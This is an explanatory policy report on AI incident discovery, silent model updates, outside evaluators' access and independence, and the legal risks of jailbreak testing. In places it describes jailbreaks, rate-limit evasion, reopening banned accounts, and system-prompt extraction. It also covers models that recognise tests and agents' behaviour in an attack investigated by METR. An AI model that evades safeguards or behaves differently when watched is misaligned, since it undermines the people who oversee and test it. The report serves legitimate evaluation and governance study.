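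Progress reports are an unusually rich source for investigators, but employees exaggerate in them. OpenAI found that the operators had claimed credit for events they did not cause, so it had to check their claims against public sources. OpenAI was also fortunate that the operators used ChatGPT to write the reports. AI-generated propaganda was a minor part of their work, so without the reports OpenAI might have seen only a few forged documents and scripts.

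The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. The articles that OpenAI found appeared from July 2025 to October 2026, but these dates do not show when the operators began to use ChatGPT or when OpenAI noticed them. The campaign's social media comments drew little attention. Its articles may have reached more people, since one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though those followers did not necessarily read the articles.

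OpenAI could close the accounts but not remove the articles, and it did not name the outlets that published them. NBC News found that the Middle East Monitor had published at least 21 articles credited to four of the invented authors. The site then took down their author pages. Posts by another were still on the American site Daily Kos when NPR asked about them.

A ban may also do little to stop determined operators. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the Russians had reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had described another operation, probably Russian, that returned after a ban. It used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video generators, and OpenAI could not see those companies' records.

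### Sexualised images from Grok

Around January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Grok posted many of the images on the social network X, where users, journalists and the people in the photographs could see them. xAI restricted the image tool to paying customers, and later announced that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothes. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

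Nobody needed private logs to discover this problem. It was also easy to foresee, because people had already misused open-weight image generators in the same way. xAI has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, but none of the four risks that every signatory must consider covers such images. A provider could therefore monitor all four risks carefully without looking for these images.

### Changes that nobody announces

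OpenAI replaced the model in ChatGPT twice within a week during the flattery episode, but kept the name GPT-4o throughout. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders can find out about such changes. They call an update silent if it materially affects what users experience and the provider does not publicly link it to a named version and a date. The update may change the model itself or something around it, such as a filter, the system prompt or the software that selects which model answers.

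An undisclosed change can make an earlier evaluation misleading. Suppose a hospital tests a model in March and finds unsafe advice in 2 of 500 answers. In April the provider replaces the model but keeps its name. The March result now describes a model the hospital no longer uses, but its staff have no reason to test again. If they retest anyway and find 15 unsafe answers, they cannot tell whether the model, the filter or the system prompt is responsible. Similarly, when a reported jailbreak stops working, researchers cannot tell whether the provider fixed the weakness or only switched to another version, in which case the next switch could bring it back.

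Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their scorecard has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, on topics such as version names, change records, model retirement and safety evaluations. One person assigned the scores, using public documents, archived web pages and ordinary API access. The average score was 16.4. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

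Providers did better at publishing information than at connecting it to the model that customers receive:

| What an outsider could find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a date or version | 9 |
| A public record of changes | 8 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| A documented way to keep using one exact version | 5 |
| A record of changes that points out those relevant to safety | 2 |
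| A list of the exact version behind each general model name | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the model supplied is the one evaluated | 0 |

Three or four providers describe changes in the behaviour of existing models (the paper gives both numbers). Anthropic is the only provider that names the version it tested, and it does so only partly, because some of its published results come from other internal versions.

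OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers who use the API choose dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The document does not link these names to the dated versions, so an auditor cannot tell which version produced the results. Chatbots are even harder to trace, because none of the seven providers that run one discloses which dated version its chatbot uses.

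The company that hosts a model can also change how the model behaves. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven such hosts separately. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same model may answer differently on each. Another host, Replicate, gives each version a code calculated from its contents, so a tester who records the code can check later whether the version has changed. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that better identification is technically possible.

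The study has several limits. A second researcher checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently. Meta's API was partly closed to outsiders during the research. The scores cover only what the public can verify, and the AI Office may learn more from a confidential Model Report.

Most importantly, the study measures disclosure, so it does not estimate how often providers change a model without telling anyone, or how often such changes do harm. In its clearest example of a changing model, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months, but it listed them in its public notes.

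The paper finds that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking (standardised testing), but only Cohere's terms mention it. The other five forbid customers to develop competing products, a ban that might or might not apply to a researcher's tests.

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers. A large change in a model's abilities or refusals would require a new evaluation. A measurable shift in its answers to a fixed set of questions would require updated documentation. Any change to a filter, system prompt or similar component would require an entry in a public log. Regulators would still have to set the thresholds, and providers might adjust their models to do well on the fixed questions. The second trigger might have flagged the GPT-4o update, which made the model more flattering, but a harmless change of tone could shift the answers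 just as much.

### Who notices first

Anthropic discovered the spying campaign because the evidence was in its own records. The victims could see an intruder in their networks but probably not which AI model the intruder was using. The evidence about the Grok images was public, so outsiders did not depend on the provider for it. The GPT-4o case falls between these two, since OpenAI's testers had a vague suspicion and users then supplied much clearer evidence.

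Outsiders can discover an incident before the developer traces its source. Fact-checkers and officials had already responded to some of the Russian campaign's false claims, but OpenAI could connect those claims with the people behind them. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI linked the attack to its own models.

These few cases cannot show what share of problems providers find themselves. Anthropic writes that it selects its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Providers also have less reason to publicise misuse they overlooked for a year than misuse they stopped in ten days. Attackers who were never caught do not appear in any report, including larger ones such as Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

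For the same reason, a rise in reported cases does not necessarily mean a rise in harm. If 1,000 people misuse a model in one year and the provider catches 10% of them, it can report 100 cases. If misuse falls to 800 people the next year but the provider catches 20%, reported cases can rise to 160. Comparisons between companies have the same flaw, because a provider that searches harder for misuse and publishes more of what it finds will appear to have the more dangerous model.

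## What access do outside evaluators get, and on whose terms?

Providers choose which of their findings to publish, so outsiders who want to check the rest have to test the models themselves. A tester with an ordinary account sees only the finished answers, while an evaluator invited by the company may read internal records and question its engineers. The Code obliges signatories to give some outside evaluators more than an ordinary account. But the best-documented cases of deep access come from private agreements whose terms the companies largely set.

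### From the public product to the company's files

| What the tester gets | What it helps to establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary product or API | How the model behaves for customers | Why it refused or failed |
| A higher limit on requests | How often rare failures occur | What causes them |
| The chain of thought | The reasons the model wrote down | Whether those reasons produced the answer |
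| A helpful-only version | What the model can do if its safeguards fail | Whether it is still holding back |
| Internal activations or the full parameters | What happens inside the model, and how retraining changes it | How the company trained and tested it |
| Company documents and staff | The model's history, earlier test results and known failures | Whether the company has shown everything relevant |

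A limit on requests matters because many failures are rare. Suppose a jailbreak works once in 2,000 attempts. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 6,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work. That takes two months at 100 requests a day, but less than a day at 10,000. A tester who keeps to the terms cannot get round the limit by opening more accounts, as a criminal can, and may conclude that the model is safer than it is.

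A model's chain of thought helps a tester interpret its answer. If the model declines to sabotage a task but its chain of thought shows that it suspects a test, the refusal is weak evidence of how it would treat a real customer.

Access to a helpful-only version, which is trained not to refuse requests, lets evaluators measure a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards. Suppose a released model refuses all 200 of a tester's questions about a dangerous virus. If the helpful-only version answers 150 of them correctly, only the safeguards keep that knowledge from the public, and a new jailbreak would be serious. If it answers only 10 correctly, even a perfect jailbreak would give an attacker little help.

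Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. Researchers can search them for signs of something missing from the model's written output, such as recognition that it is being tested. Logits are the scores a model gives to each possible next word, and testers can use them to estimate the chance of a dangerous answer without waiting for one to appear. Gradients show how small changes to the input or the parameters would alter the output, which speeds up the search for jailbreaks. Someone with the full parameters can do all of this on their own computers, and can also retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed.

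Evaluators can learn things from a company's documents and staff that they cannot learn from experiments on the model, such as whether the company saw the failure they found during its own training runs and what it did about it. Deeper technical access does not replace these sources. For example, anyone can download an open-weight model and still not know what data its developer used, but an engineer may be able to explain this even to an evaluator who has no access to the parameters.

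METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, has based several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports largely on documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, along with further private evidence in writing and in conversation. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had five passages that the public version left out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such material lets a reviewer find gaps in a company's reasoning, but finding errors in the underlying measurements also requires access to the data or the model.

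### Two duties in the Code

Two provisions of the European Commission's Code require signatories to involve outside evaluators. Appendix 3.5 requires external evaluation in every full risk assessment, which signatories carry out before release and again after a material change. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give evaluators access while the model is on the market.

| | External evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Access after release (Measure 3.5) |
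|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | "Adequately qualified" and independent | An "adequate number", independent, whom the signatory selects by published criteria |
| Model access | As appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, chains of thought, activations, gradients and logits | The most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought of both where available |
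| Other information | As appropriate, the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results | None specified |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods | None specified |
| Exceptions | The model is "similarly safe or safer", or the signatory could not appoint qualified evaluators | The model is "similarly safe or safer" |
| Use of the evaluators' data | No storage or analysis without their permission | Only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and no training without their permission |

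Appendix 3.5 provides for deeper access than Measure 3.5, but the signatory appoints the evaluators for a particular assessment. Measure 3.5 does not assign evaluators a task, so they can look for problems that nobody thought to include in the assessment. However, it does not give them a right to access activations, documents or staff, and it does not cover a more capable model that the company keeps for internal use.

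Appendix 3.5 requires qualified evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and security procedures. If they need confidential information, they must also agree to protect it. The Code's indicative qualifications for testing teams include a relevant doctorate, authorship of a widely used test, or three years' work in the field. A skilled hobbyist with none of these could qualify through equivalent experience, but would have to persuade the signatory.

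A signatory can rely on the second exception in Appendix 3.5 only if it started its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it found. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The wording does not address what happens if qualified evaluators refuse the contract. A company could offer terms that no careful evaluator would sign, fail to appoint anyone, and claim the exception.

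The Code's duty is still stronger than what the industry had proposed for itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes the practices of the large developers in the forum, recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims or add expertise. Signatories to the Code must get an outside assessment unless one of the listed exceptions applies.

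#### What counts as adequate access

The Code lets signatories provide the access in Measure 3.5 through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the model's parameters. They can admit fewer people to the version with the fewest safeguards than to the ordinary version, and set stricter criteria and security rules for it.

"Free" presumably means free of charge, but the Code does not say how much free use is enough. Serious testing can be expensive. METR estimates that it used about 400,000 dollars' worth of free credits in one investigation at OpenAI. A signatory could accept every evaluator, give each one 1,000 dollars' worth of credits, and still rule out work on that scale.

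The limits on the use of evaluators' data protect the tests themselves. If a provider trained its model on an evaluator's 200 questions about viruses, the model might learn to refuse those questions but still answer reworded versions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' independence and results are difficult to trust without adequate privacy for evaluators. An evaluator who uses the provider's API has to trust the provider not to study the questions. Running the model on the evaluator's own computers would keep the questions private, but the provider would have to hand over the model's parameters.

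#### Applying for access

Longpre and colleagues complained that researchers without company contacts might never hear back from existing access programmes. Published criteria should help these researchers, but Measure 3.5 sets no deadline for answering applications and does not require reasons for a refusal or a way to appeal.

METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on an open application process. OpenAI, for example, invited METR. The work therefore does not show whether signatories admit evaluators by published criteria. If the AI Office publishes the answers to its August questions about evaluators' access, they should be better evidence.

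### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three researchers investigate how its agents had behaved. Two worked for METR, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety research group Redwood Research, was a METR contractor. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

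The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and let them talk with staff. METR took no payment apart from the free credits.

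OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary that the agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration related to the attack. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies. The team could therefore establish what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. OpenAI's first internal alert came on 27 June, within the period, but the agreement did not cover how the company handled it.

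OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought, citing intellectual property, whereas METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. It did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

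Some readers blamed OpenAI for these limits. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one objected that the company demanded "extremely restrictive terms" and then took credit for having an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that this may require a law.

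METR itself wants deeper investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. Such work takes time, and a narrower first inquiry can give the public the basic facts sooner; METR published its report about six weeks after the attack. The short visits are therefore easier to defend than the choice of subject, since investigators may be unable to explain an incident if the company bars them from asking about a possible cause.

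### What Anthropic redacted

METR had more time at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. METR again accepted free use of the models but no payment.

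The subject was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That speedup affects how soon dangerous abilities may arrive. Outsiders cannot measure it by testing a released model, and Measure 3.5 gives them no right to this kind of internal evidence.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything from the report that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Readers can therefore learn that METR thinks Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but they cannot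 check most of METR's reasons.

METR criticised Anthropic despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Redaction has mattered less in other projects. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought. METR found that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Meta took part although it has not signed the Code, so a company may have its own reasons to admit evaluators, but Meta could also decline next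 time.

### Government institutes

Some government bodies also test models under agreements with companies. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that it had tested two OpenAI models with their safeguards off. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* discusses access as one of the conditions for effective testing.

The British institute has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs of the Code's drafting noted, so its access depends on the companies' cooperation. A company that disliked its findings could offer it less access next time. The AI Office can demand access by law if it opens its own evaluation, so a company could not lawfully restrict its access in the same way.

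### Can a paid evaluator be independent?

The Code's definition of independence rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. It also calls for contractual safeguards and suitable policies on conflicts of interest.

The definition allows a provider to pay an evaluator, but the evaluator must not depend on that provider. A laboratory with an income of 5 million euros that earns 50,000 from a provider could lose the contract with little effect. If the provider supplied 3 million, losing the contract would probably force the laboratory to dismiss staff, and its managers would know this when they edited the report. The laboratory would probably meet the definition in the first case and fail it in the second, but the Code does not set a threshold.

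At a July 2026 workshop with evaluation experts from 19 organisations, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, participants suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The Office says its current views may change.

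Even a strict limit on fees would leave gaps, because the definition concerns only the company whose model is being tested. A laboratory that earned a quarter of its income from each of four providers might pass, although it would depend on the industry. A laboratory controlled by a competitor of the tested company might also pass.

An evaluator that takes no money from companies still needs them to grant access. METR writes that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. During the OpenAI investigation, it knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, and few evaluators are so open about this pressure. But its policy of refusing payment cannot remove the pressure, because the company also decides whether to invite it back.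 METR also gives technical assistance to the AI Office, which has to judge whether evaluators are independent.

#### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published its own standard, AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in December 2025. Transluce, the non-profit evaluator that founded and chairs the forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio were among the first to adopt it.

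In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes the main rules on independence. The provider must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose any relevant conflicts of interest. The checklist covers, for example, whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the provider or a direct competitor. Evaluators must also disclose certain shareholdings.

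Bak-Coleman thinks these rules miss obvious conflicts. The employment question covers only simultaneous work, so an evaluator who left the company last month, or is about to join it, can answer no. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and METR answered no. Medical and scientific journals usually also ask about past years, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months.

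The example reflects worse on the checklist than on METR, because Bak-Coleman learnt of the talks from METR's own disclosures. The general duty to disclose conflicts can reveal facts that the specific questions miss, but only if the evaluator recognises them as conflicts and discloses them honestly. Adding questions about recent work and job offers would take little effort.

AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a competitor of the evaluated company from controlling the evaluator. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, would be one of its embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. The public announcements do not indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the investment shows a potential conflict of interest rather than a biased result. If Anthropic still holds its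 stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue the work.

#### The open letter on embedded evaluators

By September 2026, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out what such arrangements should include:

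- evaluators whom no frontier AI company owns or governs, and who have full editorial control
- several organisations with different expertise, who can publish their disagreements
- publication of findings and evidence, with time-limited redactions for a few listed reasons
- protection from retaliation, and funding that survives an unflattering report
- access equivalent to that of the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders

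The letter rules out other significant business with the company and payment that depends on the findings, but it does not rule out an ordinary fee. OpenAI's terms for METR, which predate the letter, would have failed at least one of its conditions, because they let OpenAI remove any non-public information. The letter would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's redactions are harder to judge, because much of the information that could help a competitor is also intellectual property. Several signatories lead organisations that companies might hire or invite as evaluators, so they have an interest in wide access, although the disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules they call for would apply to them too.

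#### Who should pay?

Some proposals would separate an evaluator's income from the company it tests. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. No single company could then punish an evaluator by cancelling a contract. But the forum belongs to the companies, so the fund would need managers they could not replace.

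The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from suppliers they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to companies, evaluators would have less reason to please a company in order to be invited back.

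### How much access should providers give?

Providers have good reasons not to give every qualified applicant full access. They cannot recall a copy of a model's parameters, and each additional person with access gives thieves another target. A criminal who obtained a helpful-only version would not need to find a jailbreak. Because of such risks, the Code requires background checks on employees and contractors who might obtain access to unreleased parameters.

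These reasons justify vetting, secure rooms and small numbers of evaluators for the most dangerous versions, but not withholding those versions from all outsiders, because a model's refusals can hide the abilities that matter most. Poor access can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. An evaluator who tests a model without its filters, and doesn't know about them, may report a danger that customers could never encounter, so providers can also benefit from letting evaluators see more.

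The need to protect trade secrets explains limits on publication better than limits on access. Anthropic let METR read evidence that it did not want competitors to see, then redacted the public report. The redactions kept the public from checking METR's reasoning, but METR could still reach a conclusion that was partly unwelcome to Anthropic. A regulator bound by confidentiality could read the full version without revealing anything to competitors.

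Testing on the company's premises protects the model's parameters but leaves the company in control of the records. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks or do more to protect AI companies than people. At OpenAI, the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only because they noticed the gaps and the company agreed to fill them. If evaluators could draw their own sample from a full index of the records, the company could no longer choose which ones they saw, and it would not have to reveal any more of them.

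## What legal risks does someone take who tests a model without permission?

METR had OpenAI's permission to study its agents, but a doctoral student who signs up for ChatGPT has only the permission every customer gets under the terms of service. If she violates those terms, the company can close her account. It might also sue her, and the state could prosecute her if she has broken a hacking law.

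### The contract and the account

Anyone who opens an account with an AI provider accepts a contract, which usually includes a usage policy listing what customers may not do with the model. Longpre and colleagues explain that breaking the policy also breaks the contract, and that the provider can respond by closing the account or suing. In March 2024, they found that the leading companies' terms prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws.

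The terms were still broad in late 2025. OpenAI barred customers from bypassing its safety measures or rate limits, and from extracting output automatically. Anthropic prohibited jailbreaking a model to get harmful output without the company's prior authorisation. Google banned attempts to bypass its safety filters, but said it might make exceptions, for example on scientific grounds. Anthropic and Google thus recognised that some testing is legitimate, but each company decides which testing to allow.

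A ban on automated extraction is hard to apply to an API, which exists so that software can send requests, so a careful tester has to work out which terms govern which product. Abraham and Bucknall found bans on developing competing products, which are just as unclear for a university group that publishes tests and also trains small models.

To win damages for breach of contract, a provider generally has to prove to a court that it suffered a loss, and a researcher who paid the normal price for a few thousand prompts may not have caused one. But the provider can suspend the researcher's account without going to court. Researchers often need the same account for other work, so a suspension may disrupt more than the project that led to it.

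### American hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Companies can also sue under the Act, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. For a long time, prosecutors and companies argued that breaking a website's terms alone could violate the Act.

The Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, though not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his access, because the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and he had only misused a part that was open to him. It compared asking whether someone has access to asking whether a gate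 is up or down.

The gate to the model is up for a tester with an ordinary account. The Court did not decide whether a gate must be technical or a contract can also create one. It is also uncertain whether a model's refusal counts as a gate. The better argument is probably that it does not, because the model is already running for the customer and a jailbreak only makes it write different text. That argument is much weaker if the jailbreak makes the model open another customer's files.

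Returning after a ban is riskier than breaking the terms of service. In 2016 a federal appeals court in California held that Power Ventures, a company, had violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. A tester who receives a similar letter and then opens a new account under another name would struggle to argue that she thought she still had permission.

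The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security research covers only testers who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety. Under the policy, some minor breaches of a website's terms, such as creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites, are also not enough for a federal charge. This helps people who study discrimination, since they often invent applicants.

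However, the policy binds only federal prosecutors, and the Department can change it. State prosecutors can still bring charges under state computer crime laws, and companies can still sue.

### Copyright law and digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. A successful claimant can choose damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court treated each of 4,000 jailbreak attempts as a separate act, the total would be between $800,000 and $10 million.

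Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. One already covers good-faith security research. For the 2024 round, a petitioner named Weiss requested another for research on bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, and a group of academics supported a wider exemption for "trustworthiness" research, which would cover studies of discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful output. The Justice Department also backed an extension to research on bias, according to HackerOne (2025), a company that runs bug bounties.

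The bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that the purposes were "effectively without any limit at all". They also feared that people would use the exemption to pirate films.

#### Why the Copyright Office refused

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the exemption, mainly because researchers did not appear to need it. The Librarian of Congress adopted final rules based on the Office's advice, and they took effect on 28 October 2024 (Library of Congress, 2024).

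The Office considered only AI that companies run as an online service, such as ChatGPT, because the researchers had not shown any obstacles to studying models they could download. It then examined the account requirements, rate limits and safeguards that the researchers said they had to circumvent.

A login controls access, so breaking into someone's account could violate section 1201. But researchers who lose an account typically open another with a different card and telephone number, or borrow a colleague's account. They are then using valid credentials, which most district courts that have considered the question do not regard as circumvention.

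The law against circumvention concerns locks that open when someone supplies something, such as a password, whereas a rate limit makes users wait. Many researchers deal with a limit by programming longer pauses after each error, which OpenAI's documentation recommends. Others keep changing the internet address they send requests from. The Copyright Office thought this was probably not circumvention either, but it had little evidence.

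The Office's reasoning about safeguards matters most for jailbreaks. It found that a jailbreak prompt goes through the same processing as any other prompt and does not disable the safeguard. The filters are also difficult to describe as a lock, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets past them and they sometimes fail when nobody is attacking them. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of content related to phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords).

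The Office added that the research would probably be lawful fair use even if it involved copyrighted material. It also worried that an exemption might imply that any method it left out was illegal. But it stressed that it was not endorsing the practice of opening new accounts after a ban, and had decided only that section 1201 did not cover it.

#### How far researchers can rely on the ruling

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on such matters, supported an exemption. NTIA (2024) agreed with the Office about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about some jailbreaks. In its view, a researcher circumvents a lock by using a jailbreak to obtain a system prompt the model was trained to keep secret, as Pliny the Liberator said he had done with ChatGPT.

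A provider has a stronger case against someone who extracts a system prompt than against someone who carries out an ordinary jailbreak. A system prompt is written text, so copyright may protect it, and the provider has tried to hide that text. But the training that hides it is as unreliable as any other safeguard, so a court could decide either way.

Courts also do not have to follow the Copyright Office, which based its opinion on the evidence it had in 2024. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy still thinks researchers now have grounds to dismiss a legal threat under section 1201 over common techniques. One of the two people who wrote this assessment had argued for the exemption at the Office's hearing, and so might have preferred to emphasise the remaining danger. The Center warns that breaking encryption for purposes other than security probably remains illegal.

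The next round of Section 1201 exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives supporters of new exemptions until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence and opponents until 22 February 2027, with replies due by 22 March 2027. The resulting exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), written for investors, reports that the Copyright Office intends to renew the exemption for security research. The Office has sorted requests for new exemptions into ten classes. Gayed names only some of them, including smart televisions, video games and repairs, and does not mention AI research. Petitions closed on 24 August, so later proposals will have to wait for the following round.

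### Hacking law in Europe

Directive 2013/40/EU requires EU countries to make it a crime to access an information system intentionally and without right by infringing a security measure, at least if the case is not minor. According to the directive's preamble, breaking a user policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. A tester who only sends prompts from her own account therefore has an argument similar to the one from *Van Buren*. But countries write their own hacking offences and can punish more than the directive requires.

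National offences can be broad. Before Portugal changed its law, any unauthorised access could in principle be a crime there, according to *Ethical Hackers and Cybercrime*, a commentary by the law firm ECIJA. HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* explains that Decree-Law 125/2025 created an exception for people who help to identify vulnerabilities in good faith. The decree was due to take effect on 3 April 2026, according to CIBERIA's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*.

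The exception applies only if researchers do not act for economic advantage or violate protected personal data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*. Someone who tests a chatbot in the hope of a reward may therefore need legal advice first. The exception is also tied to cybersecurity, so a researcher who uses a jailbreak to reveal a model's biases could not safely assume that it applies.

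#### The United Kingdom

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter than the EU's minimum because the basic offence does not require breaking a security measure. A person commits it by accessing a program or data when they know they lack the consent of someone entitled to give it. Since the provider gives its consent through its terms, a prosecutor can argue more easily than in the EU that breaching them made the access unauthorised. The 1990 Act had no defence for good-faith research.

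Dan Jarvis, the security minister, promised to look at adding a defence. In a speech on 3 December 2025, he said the government should welcome researchers instead of shutting them out (Computer Weekly, 2025). In a written answer to Parliament in February 2026, he said the government was still reviewing the Act (Jarvis, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). Opposition MPs pressed for faster progress in a debate the next day (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). The Conservatives' proposal would have required the government to review the need for a defence within 12 months of the bill becoming law.

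In May 2026 the government put the reform into its National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign, which had long lobbied for a change, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that this was "a genuine turning point". But Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, told the site that researchers had hoped for a defence covering good-faith security research and that what was proposed was "much narrower". Relying on the proposal may be especially risky for a tester who is not a security professional.

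### When a test brings up personal data

Data protection law can apply even if the tester has not hacked anything. In the EU, a researcher who collects real names and addresses from a chatbot becomes responsible for that data under the GDPR, which limits what she may do with it much as it limits a provider. Her legal basis for using the data may be a legitimate interest in exposing the leak. The GDPR eases some duties for research, and national laws may ease others for academic or journalistic work, so her duties can differ by country.

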